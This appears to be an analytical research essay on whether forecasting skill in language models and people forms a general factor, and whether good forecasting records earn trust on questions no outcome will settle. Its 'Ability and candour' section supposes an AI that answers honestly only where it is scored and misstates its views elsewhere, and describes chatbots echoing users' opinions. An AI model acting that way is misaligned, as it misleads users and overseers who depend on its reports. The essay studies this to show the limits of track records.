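A strong positive manifold can survive this kind of correction. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and each correlates with release date at 0.7. Among models of the same age, they would still correlate at

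(0.79 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.59.

The correction shows whether the better of two models released in the same month also tends to be better at other things, which someone choosing between current models needs to know. It doesn't remove an error, because later models really are better.

Many models are also variants of the same base model. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models, about 98% of which were variants made by members of the public, mostly from a small number of base models. Suppose half the models in a sample come from a base model that scores 40% in both history and chemistry, and the other half come from one that scores 60% in both. Further training then changes each variant's two scores independently, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In each subject, the difference between the base models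 contributes a variance of 10², or 100, and the further training contributes 25, so history and chemistry scores will correlate at 100/125, or 0.8, across the whole sample but not at all among variants of the same base model. A sample of thousands of models may therefore contain only a few dozen that are truly different.

### Subjects that depart from the factor

Xie and colleagues looked at language models' scores on 56 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from law to virology. The median correlation between scores on two subjects was 0.92. In psychology, nutrition and philosophy, the models ranked in almost the same order as they did overall.

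College mathematics was the main exception: its ranking correlated with the overall one at only 0.44. The correlation was 0.70 for global facts and 0.85 for both abstract algebra and machine learning. Test length doesn't explain the lower correlations well, since US foreign policy had just 99 questions and its ranking correlated with the overall one at 0.99. But the mathematics subjects were among the hardest, and on hard multiple-choice questions a larger share of the right answers are lucky guesses. The lower correlations probably reflect both noise and real specialisation in quantitative work.

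A test that measures general intelligence in people may also measure something else in models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. But scores on Raven's matrices, when presented as pictures, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With just ten models, the true value of this second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Many models also have trouble reading images, which can hide any reasoning ability they have.

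Forecasting could be like psychology, where the general ranking is nearly all one needs, or like college mathematics.

### Whether forecasting has its own factor

None of these factor analyses includes a forecasting benchmark. But Zhu's study addressed the same question for four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step computer tasks, and its two tests would also work for forecasting.

The first, structural test removes the effect of release date and checks whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. They didn't. The second, predictive test estimates a benchmark's scores from the other 11, using either a simple average or several factors. For the four work benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variance and three factors accounted for 81%. This gain is small but larger than chance would explain, although it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on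 decision trees, which fitted the data less well. So even when a set of benchmarks doesn't form its own factor, a single number can miss something about the models.

To apply the tests to forecasting, researchers would need several scores for each model, such as separate ones for elections, conflict and economics, because a factor can't be found from a single score. The models should also use the same harness and not see market prices. Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament comes close to meeting these conditions. It had 297 scored questions, enough for about 74 in each of four subjects, and 62 of its 173 bots were Metaculus's own. With 62 bots, a correlation of 0.5 between two subjects would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. This would show that skill carries over between subjects, but not precisely how much. Many of the bots also run related models, so the uncertainty would be greater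 than this interval suggests.

### The venture tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of forecasting with other abilities, using a contest about crowdfunding. The researchers chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the website Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the data could not have included the results. Each model was shown every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned the resulting 870 comparisons per model into a ranking of the projects.

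Each ranking's score was its correlation with the ranking of the sums actually raised, which ran from $10 to about $482,000. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, putting about 79% of pairs in the right order. Three investors with MBAs scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined choices of 346 managers scored 0.19.

Csaszar and colleagues then checked which benchmarks predicted the scores of 19 models.

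| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with tournament score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.20 | 4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.30 | 9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.57 | 32% |
| All three together | | | 44% |

They conclude that forecasting depends more on reasoning across fields than on knowing facts or writing code. The evidence for this is thin. With 19 models, the correlation of 0.57 between forecasting scores and Humanity's Last Exam has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.81, which overlaps heavily with the intervals for the other two benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is the hardest of the three, so it may simply be better at separating strong models from one another. The analysis also didn't control for the models' release dates.

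These shares may make foresight look more separate from general capability than it is, because the tournament scores were noisy. When the researchers repeated the contest with 26 other projects, the models' two rankings correlated at 0.54. If this is roughly the reliability of the scores, no benchmark could account for more than about 54% of their variance, and Humanity's Last Exam accounts for 32%. Correcting for the noise raises the exam's correlation with foresight from 0.57 to 0.57/√0.54, or about 0.78. On this estimate, most of the lasting differences in foresight are associated with performance on a difficult exam, as one would expect if forecasting mainly tracks general capability. The rest could reflect a separate ability, or aspects of general capability that a better set of benchmarks would capture.

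The contest also shows that the choice of score affects who looks skilled. Csaszar and colleagues calculated how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the best possible five raised. The managers scored 85%, while the investor with the best overall ranking scored 50%. The managers were poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes. One version of Grok 4 scored 89% with step-by-step reasoning and 42% without it. A general factor based on rankings of whole sets of projects might look different if researchers scored the same forecasts by the money they would have made.

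### How stable the rankings are

A correlation of 0.54 between two sets of about 30 projects is reasonably high for such short tests. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of projects in each set would raise it to about 0.70. Because the models stayed the same, the correlation measures consistency across projects more than stability over time.

Between tournament seasons, a developer may replace a bot's underlying model, rewrite its prompt or add a source of news, while keeping the bot's name. Preseen's bot came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and was about 40th midway through the summer one. Two other bots and two people were in the top ten both times. Luck could explain much of these changes in rank, and changes to the bots could explain more. Psychologists can treat a person's ability as fixed for a year because it changes slowly, but this assumption is hard to defend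 for bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the confidence intervals of many top ForecastBench entries overlap substantially, so the second-ranked model could easily be no better than the tenth.

ForecastBench scores dataset and market questions separately, so it should be a good test of whether systems that forecast well on one kind also do well on the other. No correlation between the two scores seems to have been published, although the results on each are public. Many more AI systems have ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions than on market questions, which suggests that the two scores aren't interchangeable.

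Even a published correlation between dataset and market scores would be hard to interpret. Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that short-term and dataset questions are overrepresented among them. Scores on market questions are therefore probably less reliable. If the reliabilities were 0.9 for dataset questions and 0.5 for market questions, two scores that measured the same ability would correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67. Models that copy the market price would lower the correlation further, since they all get similar market scores however well they handle data. The steady improvement of models over time would raise it. A fair test would compare models from the same period that hadn't seen the market price.

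### Uneven results

Preseen's bot also won Metaculus's Market Pulse tournament, which covers only finance, ahead of every human entrant. This win and the bot's poor interim result in the summer Cup are weak evidence that it specialises in finance, especially as it had come third in the spring Cup, which covered the usual mixture of subjects. The idea is still plausible, because finance has plenty of historical data that a program can collect and analyse quickly.

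The Forecasting Research Institute found that models did worse on conditional questions, and according to Alexander, the models seemed to misunderstand the questions. One possible mistake is to give the chance that both events happen. Suppose a model thinks the Democrats have a 60% chance of winning an election, and that a stock market crash has a 10% chance if they win. The correct answer to "If the Democrats win, how likely is a crash?" is 10%, but a model making this mistake would answer 6% (0.6 × 0.1).

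Researchers Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person, and are preparing a benchmark to find out. AI roughly equals superforecasters on ordinary questions, so its strengths appear to differ from theirs. But this is a difference in average performance, and the models that are best at ordinary questions could still be the best at conditional ones. In that case, a general factor would cover both.

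Forecasting AI progress seems to be hard for everyone. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction are a weakness. Human and AI forecasters share this weakness, so it doesn't show that their abilities differ.

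### Training on some questions and testing on others

Training experiments can show why scores correlate, which the correlations alone can't. Researchers can make identical copies of a model, train each on a different kind of question, and test them all on every kind. If forecasting were a single ability, practice on one kind of question should improve scores on the others. This experiment is harder to run on people, who can't be copied and who keep learning from other sources while it runs.

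Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a set of training questions called OpenForesight. They started with about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including CNN and the Irish Times. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, and a second removed those that were vague or that the article didn't clearly answer. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers, so the second model rewrote them, and the researchers discarded any that still contained the answer. After further filtering, about 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions remained.

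The questions are open-ended, such as one from a later set about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A name is much harder to guess correctly than a yes-or-no answer. A model gets half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so training on them often rewards bad reasoning.

The model gives an answer and the probability *q* that it is right. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that higher is better: a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

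*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*².

The expected score is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*², so the score rewards honesty. But a good guess on a hard question adds almost nothing. If the most likely answer has a 10% chance of being right, naming it raises the expected score by only 0.01 compared with giving up. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time.

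The researchers solved this by adding a bonus of 1 for every right answer. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes, but the 10% guess now has an expected score of 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. A model rewarded only for right answers, with no penalty for overconfidence, gave probabilities that scored worse than saying 0% every time.

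They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. For each question, they gave the model up to five news passages from at least a month before the question resolved. They also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

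The result, OpenForecaster-8B, correctly answered 33% of 302 new questions from May to August 2025. The test questions came from different news outlets than the training questions, so the model couldn't benefit from learning one outlet's habits. It had a better adapted Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size, though some larger models answered more questions correctly. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it beat several larger models but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Training on OpenForesight also improved models from the Llama and Gemma families, so the benefit wasn't limited to Qwen.

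Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each to see whether training on one question format carries over to another. They tested the copies on open-ended questions from the Guardian, where the untrained model scored −0.009, and on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended only | 0.086 | No improvement |
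| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on one question format barely helped with the other. This counts against the simplest version of a general forecasting ability, in which training on any forecasting questions improves performance on all of them. But the two sets of questions also came from different sources. The open-ended questions came from Forbes articles, while the yes-or-no questions came from Manifold, a prediction market, and covered the previous five years. Qwen3-8B may have learned the answers to many of the older Manifold questions in its original training. Further training on those would reward recall instead of forecasting, which could explain why it helped so little with open-ended questions.

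One developer found a similar limit in a larger model. Training it to predict market prices quickly improved its forecasts of those prices, but the improvement carried over poorly to other questions. The developer suspects that popular markets attract so much commentary that the model learned to find good forecasts online instead of making its own.

### Better judgment or better-stated confidence

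After forecasting training, the model in the OpenForesight study was also better calibrated on questions that don't involve the future. These came from SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro. This looks like the general habit of judging one's own answers that some psychologists have looked for in people.

Better calibration doesn't require better judgment, though. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. If training lowers that confidence to 60%, its calibration becomes perfect and its expected score rises from 0.27 to 0.36, even though it gives the same answers and is no better at identifying which are wrong.

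One of the study's own examples shows this. Asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence before training and scored −0.72. By the end of training, it answered China with 30% confidence and scored −0.09. The correct answer was India, so it was wrong both times, and most of the improvement came from lower confidence. In another example, the model's judgment improved. The question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on exchange visitors. The untrained model confidently named the head of the wrong government department, while the trained one worked out that the demand would come from the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio.

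The experiment on formats gives a rough idea of how much each contributed. The untrained model got 19.3% of the open-ended questions right. If it had given the same answers with 19.3% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.193², or 0.037, instead of −0.009. That change alone would have produced about half of the improvement to 0.086, and lowering some probabilities more than others might have produced more. Training on open-ended questions raised accuracy only to 22.4%, or about six more right answers out of 207, which could be luck.

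The model's forecasts for events up to 2028 also became more consistent with one another, but this too could come partly from caution. The researchers used ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A forecaster who always answered 50% would pass that check and most of the others. Inconsistencies fell by 44% overall on the study's main measure. The two smallest improvements, 23% and 13%, were on checks that multiply conditional probabilities together, which that forecaster would fail.

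The evidence so far shows that forecasting training makes a model's stated confidence more accurate on science and factual questions, but whether it also improves the model's judgment is open. More accurate confidence is still useful, because the model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers could help settle the question by taking the model from before this training, correcting its confidence with Platt scaling fitted to forecasting questions, and applying the same correction to its answers on SimpleQA and GPQA-Diamond. If this worked as well as the training did, the model had probably learned little more than to lower its confidence generally. If the trained model were better at giving its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, it would have learned something about judgment that carries over from forecasting to other subjects.

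## Whether a good forecasting record earns trust on uncheckable questions

People often want a good forecaster's opinion on questions that no outcome will settle in time to be useful, or at all. These *uncheckable* questions include how likely humanity is to go extinct this century, whether a research programme deserves funding, and whether a policy caused the recession that followed it. The argument for trusting a good record on such questions has three steps:

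1. Forecasters who do well in one checkable subject tend to do well in others.
2. Answering uncheckable questions well requires the same ability.
3. A good record on checkable questions is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster's answers to uncheckable ones.

Some evidence supports the first step, mostly from within politics and economics. Researchers can't test the second step in the same way because they have no outcomes to score the answers against.

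### A general factor of correctness

In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), Scott Alexander explored the idea that people who are right about one controversy, such as whether a $15 minimum wage worsens unemployment, are right more often than chance about unrelated ones, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics.

Alexander was responding to *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk. The cluster consists of people who disagree with the experts and turn out to be right. For example, the idea that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture once seemed bizarre, but is probably correct. Someone who knew no economics could look for economists who had accepted the idea early and give their economic theories a little more credence. Only disagreements with the experts count, because agreeing with them about everything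 is a good way to be right but takes no ability that the experts lack.

Even a correlation among contrarians might reflect only intelligence and education, or skill at calibration. It might also come entirely from the people who are most often wrong. People who believe in Bigfoot and astrology are probably wrong about many other things, which would produce a correlation in the whole population without showing that anyone is unusually good at being right.

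Alexander looked for evidence in a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong. A rough measure of their calibration correlated at 0.14 with IQ, 0.13 with belief in global warming and 0.06 with support for immigration. These correlations are very weak (0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variance), and on immigration no outcome shows which opinion is correct. Alexander found the Good Judgment Project more intriguing, but wanted to see its best forecasters predict sports, industry trends and the discoveries of space probes before asking them how to vote.

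In one of the essay's puzzles, two rival schools of economists answer a survey about ten historical controversies, and one school does better on nine. If the schools were equally good and the controversies unrelated, that school would win at least nine only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result doesn't show how far skill at history carries over to economics. A reader called Jiro also pointed out that people who get their beliefs from a common source tend to be right or wrong together. If every member of a school follows the same historian, their ten answers may reflect one person's judgment.

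In July 2026, Alexander applied a similar argument to AI. Companies train their models to avoid taking sides, so the models have no opinions on many questions where good thinking would be most valuable. Alexander suggested making forecasting the "opinion layer" of AI. Developers would find the way of reasoning that predicts best on forecasting benchmarks, then let models use it on contested questions. A model asked how to vote would describe what was likely to happen under each candidate and leave the user to decide which future was better.

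This proposal keeps values separate from predictions, but many of the predictions can't be checked, because only one candidate will take office and nobody will see what the other would have done. Even the winner's results are hard to interpret. As Alexander pointed out in November, a bad economy can help the opposition win and then continue after the election. A correct forecast that the economy will be worse if the opposition wins therefore doesn't show that voting for the opposition would harm the economy.

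### Two standard deviations above average

Suppose a forecaster's record on elections is two standard deviations above average, which puts them in the top 2.3%. If ability in elections and in a new field are both normally distributed and correlate at *r*, the forecaster's expected ability in the new field is 2*r* standard deviations above average. Their actual ability will vary around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

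| | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected standing in the new field | 0.6 above average (73rd percentile) | 1.4 above average (92nd percentile) |
| Range that contains 95% of such forecasters | −1.3 to 2.5 | 0.0 to 2.8 |
| Chance of being above average | 74% | 98% |
| Chance of being in the top 2.3% again | 7% | 20% |

If the correlation between skill at forecasting elections and skill in another field is 0.3, an outstanding election forecaster will probably be slightly better than most people in the other field, but has about a one-in-four chance of being worse than average. Even if the correlation is 0.7, four out of five outstanding election forecasters would not be outstanding in the other field.

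The table's figures apply only if the record measures ability perfectly. If the record's reliability is 0.85, part of the forecaster's lead was luck, and the expected standings fall to about 0.55 and 1.3.

Whom to consult also depends on the correlation. If the alternative is a specialist known to be one standard deviation above average in the new field, and the forecaster's record is perfectly reliable, the forecaster is the better choice only if the correlation is above 0.5.

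### The loading that nobody can measure

If a single general factor connects the two fields, their correlation is the product of their loadings on that factor. In the invented example, elections had a loading of 0.8, so the correlation is 0.3 if the new field's loading is 0.375 and 0.7 if it is 0.875. The two columns of the table therefore differ only in the new field's loading. Researchers can estimate that loading only by scoring people's forecasts in the new field, which they can't do without outcomes. A longer record on elections would not help, because it would only measure the forecaster's skill at elections more precisely.

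Researchers could look for checkable questions that resemble the uncheckable one, but good substitutes are scarce. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that forecasting seems to work best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write. Several overlapping questions can capture a vague idea like "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) better than a single question can, but they take more work and still miss some of it.

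Researchers could instead guess an uncheckable subject's loading from the loadings of checkable subjects. If every checkable subject they had tried had a loading between 0.6 and 0.8, they could reasonably expect a similar loading for the next subject. But this assumes that uncheckable subjects are like a random draw from the same pool, and they differ in at least one way that could matter, because nobody gets feedback on forecasts such as the probability of extinction by 2100.

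The loading could even be negative. Suppose that one forecaster always gives dramatic change a 5% chance, while another gives it 30%.

| Field | Expected Brier score of the 5% forecaster | Expected Brier score of the 30% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet field, where change happens 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Turbulent field, where change happens 60% of the time | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The 5% forecaster has a much better record in the quiet field, but anyone who relied on it in the turbulent field would be choosing the worse forecaster.

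### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing the argument on questions about human survival. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants and 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's introduction to the results, it invited superforecasters and experts on the risks, two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future. It rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

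The experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Tetlock's interest in forecasting began with a similar disagreement. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), he noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant.

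By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had resolved. The institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
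| Score reached on MMLU, the test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

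In all these cases the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. The pattern fits a general habit of expecting little change, which improves accuracy in some fields and reduces it in others, as in the invented example above.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events,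 which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change method but not trend extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about -0.15 and 0.15. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of only 0.5, that range would widen to about -0.2 to 0.2. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

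This result doesn't show that forecasting skill stops helping at long range, since nobody knows which risk estimates are right. If the typical estimate was about right, better forecasters could be closer to it on both sides, and accuracy would still not correlate with how high people's estimates were. But giving more weight to the more accurate participants wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would leave the typical risk estimate roughly where it was.

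### Whether AI progress is an exception

The forecasts in the tournament date from October 2022 or earlier, just before ChatGPT appeared, but later forecasts were also too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) checks many of them, including some by its author, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

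| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
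| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts on the tests were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey, the researchers expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two.

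Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down, but reports that some experts disagree. One reason to doubt that AI is an anomaly is that the superforecasters' four apparent mistakes about AI in the tournament may really be one large mistake, since all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply only a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But if all four were bound to happen together once progress was fast enough, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one.

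Some forecasters also did well. In early 2025, the AI Digest newsletter asked its readers to predict AI's progress that year, and 421 people took part. They were mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI fairly soon and worried about the consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%, and 1.1 for a set of machine-learning problems, against a result of 1.13. They overestimated progress on one programming test (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%).

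Their forecasts about the wider world were worse. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. As in the tournament, the two sides of the long-run disagreement, here people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later, were about equally accurate in the short run.

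AI progress can probably be forecast, but general forecasters were slow to adjust to it. A single misjudgment in 2022 can explain the tournament results, but not the new forecasts made in 2025. Todd's explanation for the delay is plausible. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. Todd had corrected this by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. Feedback fixed the problem within a year, but uncheckable questions offer no feedback, so a similar error there could persist.

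Surveys of experts raise the same difficulty over a longer period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a study published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The experts may have learned from recent progress, or they may have followed an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. We can't tell which from the change in the median until AGI arrives.

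### Good records in technology and bad ones in politics

A record of predicting AI may not carry over to predicting its political effects. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) argues for taking predictions of superintelligence seriously. One of his several reasons is that some of the people who expect it soon have impressive forecasting records. He links to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast of the next five years of AI.

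Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, divides Kokotajlo's predictions by subject. The technical ones mostly came true. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would come first, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents. The largest training run of 2024 was about the size Kokotajlo expected. But the political and cultural predictions mostly failed. The internet did not split into separate ideological versions, and AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo had feared. *AI 2027*, a later scenario Kokotajlo worked on, has a similar pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, and they still compete independently.

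Nardo thinks technical progress is easier to forecast than politics because it follows steady trends that forecasters can extend, and politics doesn't. That would make politics harder for everyone, so Kokotajlo's weaker record on politics doesn't show that he is worse at predicting it than other people. But someone deciding how much to believe a forecast needs to know how accurate it is likely to be, and even the best forecaster in a field may do little better than guessing.

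In *The Reverent in the Right*, Ben Recht (2026), who writes about machine learning, objects to inferring a gift for forecasting from predictions that come true. He argues that critics who correctly foresee the results of an imbalance of power are diagnosing its causes instead of forecasting, and that ignoring the diagnosis makes the prediction self-fulfilling. If so, a correct prediction is better evidence that the critic understands those causes than that the critic has a general forecasting ability.

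Alexander admitted that setting aside the AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty looked bad, and these examples make that decision harder to defend. Whether two governments will sign a treaty is largely a political question. General forecasters have built their records on such questions, and according to Nardo, AI specialists have done poorly on them. One good reason to doubt the forecasts is that the governments' interest in a treaty may depend on how fast AI improves, which general forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. That could justify raising the 1% forecast to several percent, but probably not ignoring it.

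The question will have an answer eventually, but too late for the people who must decide now whether to spend money campaigning for a treaty.

### Ability and candour

A forecasting record measures how accurate a system's answers are when someone is scoring them. Trusting the system on other questions also requires *candour*, meaning that it says what its best reasoning supports.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting their true probabilities on questions that resolve, but it can't penalise misstatements on questions that nobody will ever score. A system that could tell the two kinds of question apart could therefore build an excellent record while misstating its views on all uncheckable questions, and further scoring would not reveal this.

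A system can lack candour without planning to deceive. Alexander observed in July that a chatbot may work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back. Such a system could forecast elections well on a benchmark, where there is no user's opinion to repeat, but still tell a charity's director that the charity's strategy is sound because the director thinks so.

The developer's or government's interests could also influence the answers. Alexander proposes letting AI systems bet against one another in prediction markets and trusting the ones that win. This would help with questions about elections and wars, but a market can pay out only when there is an outcome, so it can't reveal a bias that affects only uncheckable questions.

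Human forecasters have motives too, but motives are a poor guide to accuracy. The leaders of AI companies have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress. Todd could check their predictions only because they had dates, and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who had read "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

### What graders can check

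People increasingly want AI systems to do conceptual and strategic work, such as deciding which problems matter or how a government should respond to a new technology. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues for using AI to forecast public questions about navigating advanced AI. It lists agreement on which actions are good and on what motivates influential people among the usual benefits of such forecasting. Nobody can score claims about either one the way they would score an election forecast.

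A commenter on *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* proposed judging such work by giving forecasters a list of options for a decision, some from language models and some from people, and asking them which were best. The commenter doubted that a model could understand a particular problem well enough to produce the best options, or choose the right problem to begin with. The reply was that some human invention would be hard to beat for a while, but that AI could take over a lot of more generic strategic work.

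This test would show which options forecasters find most promising. It would show which options are best only if the forecasters are good judges of strategy, which is what's in doubt. Following the winning option would provide some evidence, but nobody would see how the others would have turned out.

Training on such judgments adds another problem. When a developer trains a model on resolved questions, the outcomes determine the reward. For a research plan that will take decades to prove itself, the developer has to rely on graders, human or AI, and the training rewards whatever the graders find convincing. Suppose that graders' ratings correlate at 0.5 with the true quality of plans, and that the rest of the rating reflects how persuasive a plan is, which is unrelated to its quality. The plans in the top 1% by rating will be, on average,

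- 2.7 standard deviations above average in rating;
- 1.3 above average in quality;
- 2.3 above average in persuasiveness.

The chosen plans are better than average, so the graders are useful. But the plans exceed the average by more in persuasiveness than in quality, and stricter selection increases both margins in the same proportion. Training that makes highly rated plans more likely has a similar effect.

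A model could thus learn to forecast from outcomes and to plan from graders' approval. Its forecasting record would be evidence of how well the outcome-based training worked, but much weaker evidence of how good its plans are. Transfer between question formats was limited in the OpenForesight experiments, which is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of training reinforce each other.

### Many models with one mistake

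Agreement between several good forecasters on an uncheckable question is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. AI systems may share mistakes more than people do because they learn from much of the same text.

In an extreme example, *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model play many different economic forecasters. The simulated panel was often about as accurate as a human one, with identical average errors in seven of 16 comparisons, but its members hardly disagreed. The middle half of their forecasts usually spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, whereas the middle half of the human forecasts for the current year's unemployment rate spanned 0.17. Anyone who took the simulated panel's agreement as a sign of certainty would have been badly misled, because its forecasts missed by about as much as the humans' did.

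All those personas came from one model, and different companies' models would presumably disagree more. The cost of shared errors can still be high. If the errors of *n* equally accurate forecasters correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging the forecasts of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

forecasters with unrelated errors. For 100 forecasters, that is about 3.3 if the correlation is 0.3 and 1.1 if it is 0.9. Where questions resolve, researchers can measure the correlation and allow for it. On uncheckable questions they have to assume that it is the same as elsewhere. The two AI forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for the treaty could be two pieces of evidence or little more than one.

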